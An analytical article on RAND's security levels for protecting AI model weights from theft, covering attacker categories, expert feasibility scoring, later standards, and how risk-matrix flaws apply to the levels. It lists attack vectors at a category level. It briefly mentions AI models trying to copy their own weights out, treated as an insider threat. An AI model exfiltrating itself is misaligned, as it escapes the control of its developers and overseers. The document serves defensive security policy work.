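The record of past thefts is too sparse to show how likely a state is to steal an AI company's model weights. Only one or two of the most capable models of their time are publicly known to have leaked. National security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never became public. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) therefore relied mainly on expert judgment to build RAND's five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

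The security levels focus on model weights because stealing them saves a thief most of the cost of a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. The levels cover theft, copying and mimicry of the weights, but not sabotage or the theft of other secrets.

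The researchers wanted to give companies and policymakers a shared vocabulary. General security frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, so two companies can disagree widely about what it takes to stop the same attacker. To build the levels, the researchers graded attacking operations by size, listed ways to steal weights, scored how feasible each one is for each grade, and then assigned defences.

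### Five sizes of attacking operation

The grades are called operational capacity (OC) categories:

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
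| OC4: standard state operation | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades |

The categories describe operations rather than attackers, so an experienced hacker who sends the same attack to everyone counts as OC1. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

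Insiders are the exception to the pattern. OC3 groups them with crime syndicates, but a disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate and already has access to sensitive systems. The two share a category because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

Each category includes, by definition, the capacities of all those below it, so a system built to withstand OC4 must also withstand insiders. The researchers describe the categories as "thresholds along a continuum of capabilities", not as distinct groups. An operation with 30 people and $3 million is past the OC3 threshold, so it would fall into OC4 with operations three times its size. The researchers advise readers to find the category that best fits the threat they have in mind and adjust their defences where the threat differs from it.

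### What a feasibility score means

The researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. The vectors range from exploiting outdated software to bribery and military takeover. Most were included because public evidence shows that someone has used them successfully. A few were included because several experts testified to unpublished cases, or because most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge.

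Each vector has a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each OC category, which makes 190 scores. Unlike many of the scales in the oil industry papers, this one has numerical bands. A 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 2 means 20–40%, a 3 means 40–60%, a 4 means 60–80%, and a 5 means more than 80%. The chance is conditional on several assumptions:

- **The attacker** makes one attempt and is the most capable actor in the category for that attack. (A note under the published scores instead describes "a single arbitrary actor", which could lower the OC3 scores considerably.)
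- **The target** is an average technology company with only SL1 defences. If the attack is about defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, the target has that defence too.
- **Success** means that the attack directly helps the attacker steal the weights. It doesn't have to deliver them.
- **Willingness** counts as well as ability. The score includes the chance that the attacker would go ahead, given the cost and risk.

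A score of 4 for bribery by an OC3 operation therefore means that bribery would probably get a crime syndicate closer to the weights at a poorly defended company, not that the syndicate has a 60–80% chance of stealing a well-defended model. A score of 1 can mean that a state is able to carry out an attack but unlikely to risk it.

The scores came from a panel of 32 experts. Six were government information security specialists, six were prominent figures in the security industry, and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies and two specialists in insider threats.

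The experts first gave estimates on the five-point scale. The researchers then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where experts debated the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers. Each published score is therefore a rounded "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. The researchers disregarded claims that evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group can't carry out an attack it has already carried out several times.

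A single number doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, but the researchers describe this in words. The experts had similar opinions about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. Their opinions varied widely on physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, and varied more for OC4 and OC5 than for the lower categories. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

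### From scores to defences

Nevo and colleagues place defences against an attack in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack, meaning they have more than a 20% chance of success. Here is how the rule works for six of the vectors. A zero-day is a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about, and a side-channel attack reads secrets from signals a device gives off, such as stray radio waves.

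| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Getting past physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
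| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Applying the rule to all 38 vectors gives these totals:

| Category | Vectors that first score above 1 here | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 10 |
| OC2 | 5 | 15 |
| OC3 | 14 | 29 |
| OC4 | 8 | 37 |
| OC5 | 1 | 38 |

By the researchers' scores, nine vectors are feasible only for states, though they give the number as eight in their text and about a dozen in their summary. The largest jump is at OC3, where bribery, extortion and direct physical access all become feasible.

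Military takeover is the only attack that first becomes feasible at OC5, so the rule explains very little of the difference between SL4 and SL5. Most of that difference comes from stronger defences against attacks that were already feasible. For example, SL4 requires protection against only the simplest side-channel attacks, while SL5 adds measures such as injecting noise to hide the signal. The researchers settled such details by repeatedly consulting experts. They say they used the scores as a guide when listing defences but didn't follow them strictly, because they also had to consider how defences interact and how many backup layers a system needs.

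### An outcome and a checklist

Each level has a definition, which names the attackers a system should withstand, and a benchmark, which lists security controls. The lists are cumulative, so an organisation at SL3 has also put in place all the controls from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Definition | Some of the controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, least-privilege access |
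| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, specialised hardware for all external connections, four independent layers |
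| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely isolated network for storing weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave is useful because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives defenders time to notice.

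"SL3" can therefore refer to an outcome (the system would probably stop a crime syndicate) or to a checklist (the company has the listed controls). Nevo and colleagues call each list an estimate of the minimum a system needs, and say it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They suggest using the lists mainly to detect shortfalls. A company that consistently falls short of the SL3 list, and hasn't achieved the same goals in another way, may be vulnerable to OC3 attackers.

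They don't claim that a company with every listed control is safe from those attackers. They give the example of a system with comprehensive security except for a less secure copy of the weights, which a thief could take instead. Extra spending on software security also doesn't compensate for a gap in physical security or staff vetting.

The link between a level's checklist of controls and the security it provides is also weaker at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on the controls for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details for SL3. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. In 2024 the researchers considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, partly because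 some necessary hardware didn't exist, and they expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

### Levels in companies' safety policies

RAND designed the levels partly to fit the voluntary policies that AI companies had begun to publish, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework, both from 2023. These policies set a model's required safeguards based on its capabilities. According to Nevo and colleagues, the policies often graded security by the attackers a model should withstand but did not yet specify concrete measures. RAND's benchmarks offered a rough blueprint for those measures.

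A company or government must itself decide whether a model is dangerous or valuable enough to need SL4. RAND's lists then indicate what that protection would probably involve. The wording of a commitment also matters, because a company that promises to withstand crime syndicates must keep adding controls if syndicates improve. If it promises only to apply the controls on the SL3 list, it can keep that promise even if the list becomes outdated.

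### Extending the levels to research secrets

In July 2026, RAND applied the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels for protecting them, ISL1 to ISL5, and renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5. A company might aim for WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights, so "SL4" alone no longer describes a company's security.

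The attacker categories and the form of the definitions are unchanged, but the list of attacks has grown to 44, six of them new. The new attacks include using former employees, drawing out secrets in conversation, and reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder. Limits on data transfer don't stop an employee from giving away an important technique in a short conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which restricts each person to the part of the research they need to know.

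The scoring also differs from that of the 2024 report. Twenty experts judged whether each attack was feasible, yes or no, and the researchers combined their answers into a score on a five-point scale. A 3 presumably reflects the share of experts who answered yes, whereas a 3 in the 2024 report means a 40–60% chance of success, so the two sets of scores probably can't be compared directly, even though they look alike.

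Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also had the experts judge whether the proposed defences were adequate. They then calculated "gap scores" by comparing the strength of the attackers with that of the defences, and used these to revise levels that looked too weak or too strong. The 2024 researchers revised their lists through general discussion with experts. The new levels are also conditional, in that they describe what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker but let the company decide which insights are worth protecting.

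### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is turning the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The standard's contributors include security staff from frontier AI companies, but being listed as a contributor doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document.

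The draft is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialised chips and staff vetting. It leaves most other necessary controls to later versions, so it is not a complete SL5 checklist.

Systems that handle the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Physical limits on data transfer would prevent quick removal of the weights even if every other defence failed. Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels, and only people at the top level could enter the most secure areas unescorted, and only in pairs.

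The draft also defines SL5 by a different outcome. RAND's definition covers theft of weights and requires a system that could plausibly thwart "most" OC5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues drop "most" and also cover sabotage, system availability, research secrets, and model inputs and outputs. Anyone who says a system meets SL5 would now need to say which definition they mean.

RAND avoided measures that would require novel research. The draft standard requires companies to screen outside data for content designed to manipulate AI models, and to invest in better detection because current methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. The authors list such detection as an open question, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

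They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites against a state, even with several layers of encryption. If nobody can, companies would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

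## Which flaws carry over to security levels

Cox, Krisper and the other critics wrote about risk scores and risk matrices, not security levels for model weights. Each objection applies to security levels only where they share the feature that causes the flaw. The definitions and procedures below come from RAND and AI companies' published policies. The failure rates in the examples are illustrative, and conclusions without a named source are inferences.

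### Arithmetic on ranks

RAND defines each security level directly, by the attackers a system should withstand, rather than calculating it from other scores. Nobody multiplies the levels either, so renumbering them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would not change what any of them means.

People could still misuse finished levels by averaging them. Suppose a company keeps one copy of its weights in an SL4 data centre and another in an SL2 one. The average is SL3, but a thief needs only one copy and will probably go for the SL2 site. The right summary is the lower level, which can be found on any ordinal scale because it depends only on order. Averaging levels across companies is doubtful too, because the steps are uneven: from OC1 to OC5, the attackers' maximum budgets rise by factors of 10, 100, 10 and 100.

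Arithmetic on ranks does come in earlier, when RAND's researchers decide which defences belong to which level. RAND (2024) describes each feasibility score as a rough, rounded average of expert opinion. A score above 1 for a category of attacker normally brings the defence into the matching level. Imagine five experts rating an attack by crime syndicates (OC3):

| Experts' ratings | Average | Rounded score | Defence in the SL3 list? |
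|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1 | No |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 2 | Yes |

The two panels' ratings differ by one point for each of two experts. A single expert can be enough to change the rounded score. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 average 1.4 and round to 1, but changing one of the 1s to a 2 raises the average to 1.6, which rounds to 2. On RAND's scale, a 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and a 2 means 20–40%, so that expert's estimate may only have moved from 19% to 21%.

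Rounding can also give the less feasible attack a higher rating. Suppose the first panel's ratings came from estimates of 19%, 19%, 19%, 19% and 39%, which average 23%, and the second panel's came from 1%, 1%, 21%, 21% and 21%, which average 13%. The list would then include a defence against the less feasible attack and leave out one against the more feasible attack.

The numbers assigned to the categories can also change the decision. Ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 average 1.4, which rounds to 1. If the five categories were numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the 3 would become a 4 and the average would be 1.6, which rounds to 2, the second category, so the defence would be put in place.

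These examples show what rounding can do, not how RAND reached any particular score. RAND says its scores aren't strict averages and only guided the lists. But some of the published scores are close calls. Side-channel attacks score 2 for OC4, and RAND lists them among the attacks that drew the most varied opinions. If the consensus had been slightly lower, the score would have been 1 and the rule would have placed the defences against them in SL5 instead of SL4.

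The cut-off has its own weakness. RAND describes a score of 1 as "low feasibility" in one place and "likely infeasible" in another, which are different claims. An attack that works 15% of the time has an 80% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. That isn't an 80% chance of losing the weights, because the scores assume a target with only SL1 defences and count any step that brings the attacker closer as a success. But a 15% success rate is still a poor reason for a company that expects ten attempts to leave out the defence.

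### Very different systems at the same level

Range compression carries over almost unchanged. A security level covers a range of systems, just as a matrix cell covers a range of probabilities and losses. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but RAND gives no probability for "likely".

Suppose two companies each have an SL3 system. A single OC3 operation succeeds 2% of the time against one and 20% of the time against the other. If operations are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

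| Number of operations | Fails 2% of the time | Fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 20 | 33% | 99% |

Both systems would probably stop any one operation, so both fit the definition. RAND points out that the odds of a successful attack rise with the number of attempts, but it doesn't apply this to the levels. Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, because a failed attack may alert the defenders, which would lower the odds that later attacks succeed, or teach the attackers something, which would raise them.

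The range could be even wider. If "likely" meant over 66%, as it does for the IPCC, a system that failed nearly a third of the time would also be SL3. At least one of five operations against it would succeed about 87% of the time.

Security levels, like matrix cells, can hide improvements. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to move a system from SL3 to SL4 by slowing covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Time is measured on a ratio scale, so it reflects every improvement. Copying out two terabytes takes 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second, 2.3 days at 10 and 23 days at 1. A company that cut the rate from 100 to 10 megabytes a second would make the theft ten times slower but might still be at SL3.

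Google has dealt with the width of the levels by adding a "Security Level 2+" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models. The new level builds on SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the change and reports that earlier versions had recommended plain SL2 for the same risks.

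SL2+ resembles the A+ grades that regulators added to energy labels. By RAND's definition, a system that would probably stop insiders and crime syndicates is SL3, and a system that wouldn't is at most SL2. The plus sign therefore indicates extra effort beyond SL2 that falls short of SL3. This gives readers more information than "SL2" alone, but they can't tell from it which additional attackers the system would stop.

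Wide levels also make it hard to compare companies. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and becoming solidly SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker noted that none of this is public. If the estimate is right, most labs share one or two levels. Krisper observes that a factor with the same value for every risk can't help rank the risks, and a level shared by several labs wouldn't help rank those labs either. The levels would still show how far the labs are from SL5.

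### Where the lines fall

Like matrix designers, RAND's researchers chose where one category ends and the next begins. They combined attackers' funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure into a single scale, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

The line around OC3 has the clearest effect. It encloses both crime syndicates and insiders, although a company can be strong against one and weak against the other. Here are four imaginary companies, all of which would stop OC2 attackers:

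| Company | Chance of stopping a syndicate | Chance of stopping an insider | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 95% | 95% | SL3 |
| X | 95% | 40% | SL2 |
| Y | 40% | 95% | SL2 |
| Z | 40% | 40% | SL2 |

X, Y and Z have the same security level, but X should spend on insider threats, Y on hackers and Z on both. This matters most at SL2, because RAND leaves insiders out of that level's threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

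One alternative is to describe attackers on several scales. Zhang's (2026) *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* uses six: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. A disgruntled researcher would rate high on domain knowledge and low on money and organisation, while a syndicate would be closer to the reverse. Zhang designed the taxonomy to judge who could misuse openly released models for cyberattacks or weapons development, so it would need adapting for the theft of model weights.

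Rating each attribute separately also means that the resulting profiles have no single ranking. Even with only three tiers per attribute, there would be 729 possible profiles, and ranking most of them would require deciding, for example, how much money makes up for a given lack of expertise. Adding up the tiers would produce a ranking, but it would bring back the flawed arithmetic used in risk scores. RAND's single scale avoids this problem but loses information.

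A company can also change a security level's requirements after publishing them. On Anthropic's own scale, the "ASL-3 Security Standard" plays a similar role to a RAND level. The standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described the revision as minor. A system that met the new standard but not the old one would have gained the label without a change to its defences. How much this matters depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders.

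SL5, the highest level, has no upper limit. OC5 operations have budgets of up to $1 billion, but there is no OC6, so an operation with $5 billion would presumably count as OC5 too. RAND's definition of SL5 also requires only a plausible claim to stop "most" of these operations, which could cover both a system that stops 51% of them and one that stops 99.9%. After five operations, the chance of theft would be 97% for the first system and 0.5% for the second. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues omits "most", which would exclude the 51% system, but it doesn't give a number either.

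The top band of a matrix has no upper limit, so it hides how large the largest risks are, such as the theft of the invented company's core design. The top security level is also open-ended, but this matters less because RAND expects only a handful of OC5 operations and SL5 already requires more than any company had achieved in 2024. It would become a problem for a company that had reached SL5 and wanted to know whether to go further.

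The lists of controls create another kind of boundary. RAND's SL3 list includes every control from SL1 and SL2, and one of the SL2 controls is careful disposal of printed materials. Under a literal reading, a company with every control up to SL3 except that one is only at SL1, which RAND considers insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers.

RAND doesn't intend its lists to be read this way, since it lets companies reach the same goals by other means. But a regulator or customer who used a list as a pass-or-fail test would get this result. Weighting the controls by importance would help, but nobody knows the weights. The experts agreed more about which measures belong in each list than about which ones matter most.

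### Uncertainty and change

A single security level, like a single matrix cell, doesn't show how uncertain the assessor was. The definitions allow for uncertainty in one way, since levels up to SL4 require a "likely" defence but SL5 requires only a plausible claim of one. SL5 therefore involves a stronger attacker than SL4 but a less confident claim. Anyone who sees only the numbers 4 and 5 would probably assume that the confidence is the same.

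RAND gives several reasons why its assessments may underestimate the threat:

- Security experts don't know all the attacks that states can use, and most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.
- A state that has already built its tools pays far less for each extra attack than an outside estimate of the full cost would suggest.
- The analysis mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret. Companies will find it much harder to protect weights from a government that uses its powers against organisations on its own soil.

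Because of the last point, two companies in different countries could have identical defences and the same checklist level but different protection. The label "SL4" alone would not show the difference.

Levels can also go out of date. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and it warns that some could change substantially. AI is one obvious cause, and Zhang gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release because of concerns about its cyber capabilities. If amateurs gained similar tools, a system that stopped nearly all of them in 2024 might no longer do so. Its level would then fall if judged by the attackers it stops, but not if judged by a checklist. A 3 on a risk matrix also goes out of date if nobody reviews it, but reviewing it is simpler because the team updates only its own estimates, not the definition of what a crime syndicate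 can do.

### Rank reversal

The most serious criticism of risk matrices is that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The way security levels are defined rules out some of these reversals. Because RAND's attacker categories are nested, a system that would probably stop standard state operations (OC4) would also stop crime syndicates, and no system can pass SL4 and fail SL3.

Security levels also order two systems correctly against an attacker that the higher-level system would probably stop and the lower-level system would not. For example, an SL4 system is better than an SL3 system against an OC4 operation. This holds for any two levels, whereas Cox's weak consistency guarantees the order only between red and green risks.

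The guarantee does not hold against weaker attackers. Suppose an SL3 system stops 99% of OC3 operations and 40% of OC4 operations, while an SL4 system stops 75% of OC3 operations and 70% of OC4 operations. The SL3 system is then better against crime syndicates. The definitions allow this, though it is unlikely, because defences that stop 70% of state operations should stop far more than 75% of criminal ones.

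#### Reading a level as a risk

Reversals return easily once someone treats a level as a measure of risk. Suppose an SL3 system faces 20 operations a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and an SL2 system faces one operation with a 40% chance:

| | SL3 system | SL2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per year | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of theft within the year | 64% | 40% |
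| Loss if the weights are stolen | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss per year | $640 million | $40 million |

The better-protected system is more likely to have its weights stolen, and its expected loss is 16 times as large. The two systems would be equally likely to have their weights stolen if the SL3 system faced about ten operations a year.

Such cases could be common because companies give their strongest protection to their most capable models, which thieves also want most. High security levels will then tend to coincide with frequent attacks. The same kind of dependence between factors undermined the formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence for terrorism.

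RAND's defenders can reasonably reply that a level measures protection and was never meant to measure risk. Similarly, a door's fire rating gives how long the door will withstand a fire, not how likely a fire is or what lies behind the door. RAND itself writes that the levels don't imply "what security outcomes are required". On this view, the example above contains no reversal, because SL3 provides better protection than SL2 and the table ranks something other than protection.

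The reply succeeds as long as someone else works out the risk before choosing a level. Google's framework shows how this can work. It recommends a level for each dangerous capability and gives reasons:

| Model capability | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as well as OC3 groups can |
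| Gives substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and adaptation would limit the harm, so the cost of more security is probably not justified |
| Has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 | A stolen model could help a thief build more powerful ones, though it would be less useful without the systems around it |
| Can replace any of Google's teams that work on improving AI | SL4 | Theft could be catastrophic |

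The last column bases each level on reasoning about threat, consequence and cost, which is a sounder use of an ordinal scale than multiplying two ranks. But the level alone doesn't convey that reasoning. In the cyber row, Google acknowledges that states may be interested and then recommends a level that it designed mainly for other attackers. Someone who knew only that the model was at SL2+ could not tell that Google had accepted this risk.

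Protection and risk are also hard to keep separate in debate. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 policy, reports that the company names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. The commentary argues that if the industry needs SL4 to be safe, anything less from Anthropic would presumably be insufficient. This inference from a level of protection to safety may be right, but it needs an estimate of who will attack and how often, which SL4 doesn't include.

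Few policies supply the missing numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 0% for quantitative security thresholds. In that policy, which draws on RAND's recommendations, the developer promises to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for state attackers, but this wording is too vague to calculate a probability of theft.

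#### Awarding a level by checklist

Reversals also return when a company earns its level by having the listed controls. Suppose company P has every SL3 control, but an engineer has left a copy of the weights in a poorly protected backup. Company Q has only the SL2 controls and no stray copy. A syndicate might succeed 60% of the time against P and 40% of the time against Q, although P has the higher level. RAND warns about stray copies like this one.

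The checklists might also assign different levels to systems that are equally secure. If the experts who thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker are right, systems built to the SL3, SL4 and SL5 checklists would be equally secure but differ greatly in price. The SL5 checklist doesn't achieve SL5 security if the most pessimistic experts are right.

RAND's lists resemble prescriptive standards, such as the ISA/IEC 62443 series for industrial control systems. The researchers warn that a fixed set of requirements can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

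Google avoids the checklist problem by adopting RAND's goals and principles without the concrete measures, as a footnote in its framework explains. This removes the reversal in principle, since a system with a forgotten backup doesn't meet the goal. However, outsiders can count controls much more easily than they can judge whether a system is "generally aligned" with a goal. The GovAI commentary criticizes the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. A company therefore has to choose between a level that others can check but that may rank systems wrongly, and one that would rank them correctly if its own staff judged it well.

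### Credit for the next level

Security levels, like ranked lists of risks, leave out costs, fixes that reduce several risks, and how attackers respond. Unlike ranked lists, they also give a company no credit for partial progress towards the next level.

Suppose a company is at SL2 by checklist, and 40% of OC3 operations against it would succeed. It has $5 million to spend and two options:

| Option | Chance of theft per operation | Level by checklist |
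|---|---|---|
| Add the last few SL3 controls it lacks, such as a risk register and decoy systems | Falls from 40% to 36% | Rises to SL3 |
| Install hardware limits on how fast data can leave, from the SL4 list | Falls from 40% to 15% | Stays at SL2 |

A board that tracks the security level would buy the first option, although the second reduces the chance of theft six times as much. Similarly, a manager using a risk matrix may prefer a project that moves a risk across a boundary over one that reduces risk more. If the level were judged by outcome, the second option might bring the company to SL3, since the company would then stop 85% of OC3 operations.

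A serious argument for withholding credit for partial improvements is that attackers choose their route, so strengthening one does little while another stays open. Suppose a thief can choose to get in through the network, an insider or the building, and each route works 40% of the time. Cutting the network route's success rate to 5% doesn't help, because the thief can use either of the others. The chance of theft stays at 40% until all three routes are strengthened. RAND's warning that spending elsewhere doesn't make up for a gap rests on the same reasoning.

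Whether a partly finished level deserves credit therefore depends on which attack routes the remaining gaps leave open. If each missing control guards a separate route, the company has gained little so far, and a scale that gives no credit is appropriate. But a control that covers several routes can be worth having long before the rest of SL4 is in place. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows both a hacker and an insider who copies weights over the network.

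RAND advises companies to implement mature versions of one level's controls before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply from level to level. It makes an exception for companies that need to climb several levels within a few years, which may have to start the slowest measures early. The SL5 draft consists of such measures. If a company started building them now, its level might not rise for years, so funding tied to finished levels would tend to postpone the work that needs to start earliest.

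The value of a level also depends on what other companies do. Google says its recommended levels will be effective only if the whole frontier AI field applies them. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, one at SL4 and the other at SL2. A state that wants the capability will steal it from the second. If the first company pays to reach SL5, it protects its own model better but barely changes the chance that the state gets such a model. This is the same problem as the attacker with two routes to one target, except that the routes belong to different companies and neither controls the other's budget.

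### The flaws side by side

| Flaw | Feature that causes it | Do security levels have it? | What follows | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ranks | A formula that combines category numbers | No | Levels need no formula, and for several copies of the weights the lowest level is the right summary | Inferred from RAND's definitions |
| Averaging ranks | Rounded averages of expert ratings, with a cut-off | Partly, in building the lists | One expert's rating can move a defence to another level | RAND states the procedure; the examples are illustrative |
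| Range compression | Wide categories | Yes | Two SL3 systems can face theft chances of 10% and 67% after five operations | RAND states that repeated attempts raise the odds; the rest is inferred |
| Arbitrary boundaries | Someone has to choose where categories end | Yes | Insiders and syndicates share a category, SL5 has no upper limit, and one missing control can lower a level | RAND states the groupings and lists; the effects are inferred |
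| Lost uncertainty | One category per item | Yes | A level omits doubts about attackers and can go out of date | RAND states the doubts; the effect on levels is inferred |
| Rank reversal, for the attacker that separates two levels | Categories that overlap in size | No, if judged by outcome | The higher level gives better protection | Inferred from RAND's nested categories |
| Rank reversal, when a level is read as risk | Threat and consequence left out | Yes | An SL3 system can face a 64% chance of theft and an SL2 system 40% | Inferred; RAND says levels don't set the required outcome |
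| Rank reversal, by checklist | Controls counted instead of outcomes | Yes | One stray copy can make an SL3 system easier to rob than an SL2 one | RAND states the danger of stray copies; the comparison is inferred |
| Misdirected spending | No costs, and no credit for partial progress | Yes, with some justification | Companies may favour the cheapest way to finish a level | RAND states the advice on sequence; the examples are illustrative |

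## Attaching probabilities to security levels

Several of these flaws come from the wording of the levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" crime syndicates, but neither one theft nor a year without one could show that "likely" was wrong. If each level came with probabilities, readers could work out how many thefts to expect. Anyone who could observe enough systems for long enough could then compare that number with the actual number of thefts.

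### What a measurable claim would state

This table compares RAND's definition of SL4 with a version that could be tested. The figures in the last column are invented.

| Part of the claim | RAND's SL4 | Measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Theft of the weights | An outsider obtains a usable copy of one named model's weights |
| Attacker | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | The same |
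| Chance that one operation succeeds | The system "can likely thwart most" | At most 5% |
| Number of operations | Not stated | Up to three a year |
| Period | Not stated | Two years after training ends |

If the six operations are independent, the chance of at least one theft is at most 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, which might seem surprisingly high to a reader who saw only the 5%.

A probability attached to a security level needs to state the event it refers to, because the same level can cover different events. In the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a site's physical protections depend on whether its owner is mainly worried about theft of the model weights or also about sabotage and stolen research. Two sites could therefore both follow the draft and resist different attacks. The draft also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, though version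 0.1 has no measures specific to them. A model that runs all day doesn't mount separate operations with a staff and a budget, so a probability for it would have to be stated per some other unit, such as a month of use.

The number of operations is the hardest input for a company to estimate. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and itself estimates over 100 OC4 operations a year for each leading state, but both figures cover all targets. If three states each run 100 operations a year and the system stops 95% of them, a company targeted by 1% of the operations faces three a year and a 14% chance of theft, while one targeted by 5% faces 15 a year and a 54% chance. A company can't choose between these cases without guessing at foreign governments' priorities.

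One way around this is to state only what would happen if an attacker tried. In a forum comment, Brass takes SL4 to mean that if companies reach only that level, OC5 attackers should be expected to steal the weights if they make it a top priority. The company is in a good position to estimate how often such attackers would succeed, and an intelligence agency is in a good position to estimate how likely a state is to make the theft a priority. If the attackers would succeed 90% of the time, the overall chance of theft is 9% if there is a 10% chance that a state makes it a priority, and 54% if there is a 60% chance.

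### How much "likely" leaves open

RAND uses the word "likely" in its definitions of SL1 to SL4. If a system stops each operation independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of n operations succeeds is 1 − sⁿ. The last column shows a different case, explained below the table.

| Chance of stopping each operation | Theft after 1 operation | After 10 | After 100 | Any number, if one flaw decides every outcome |
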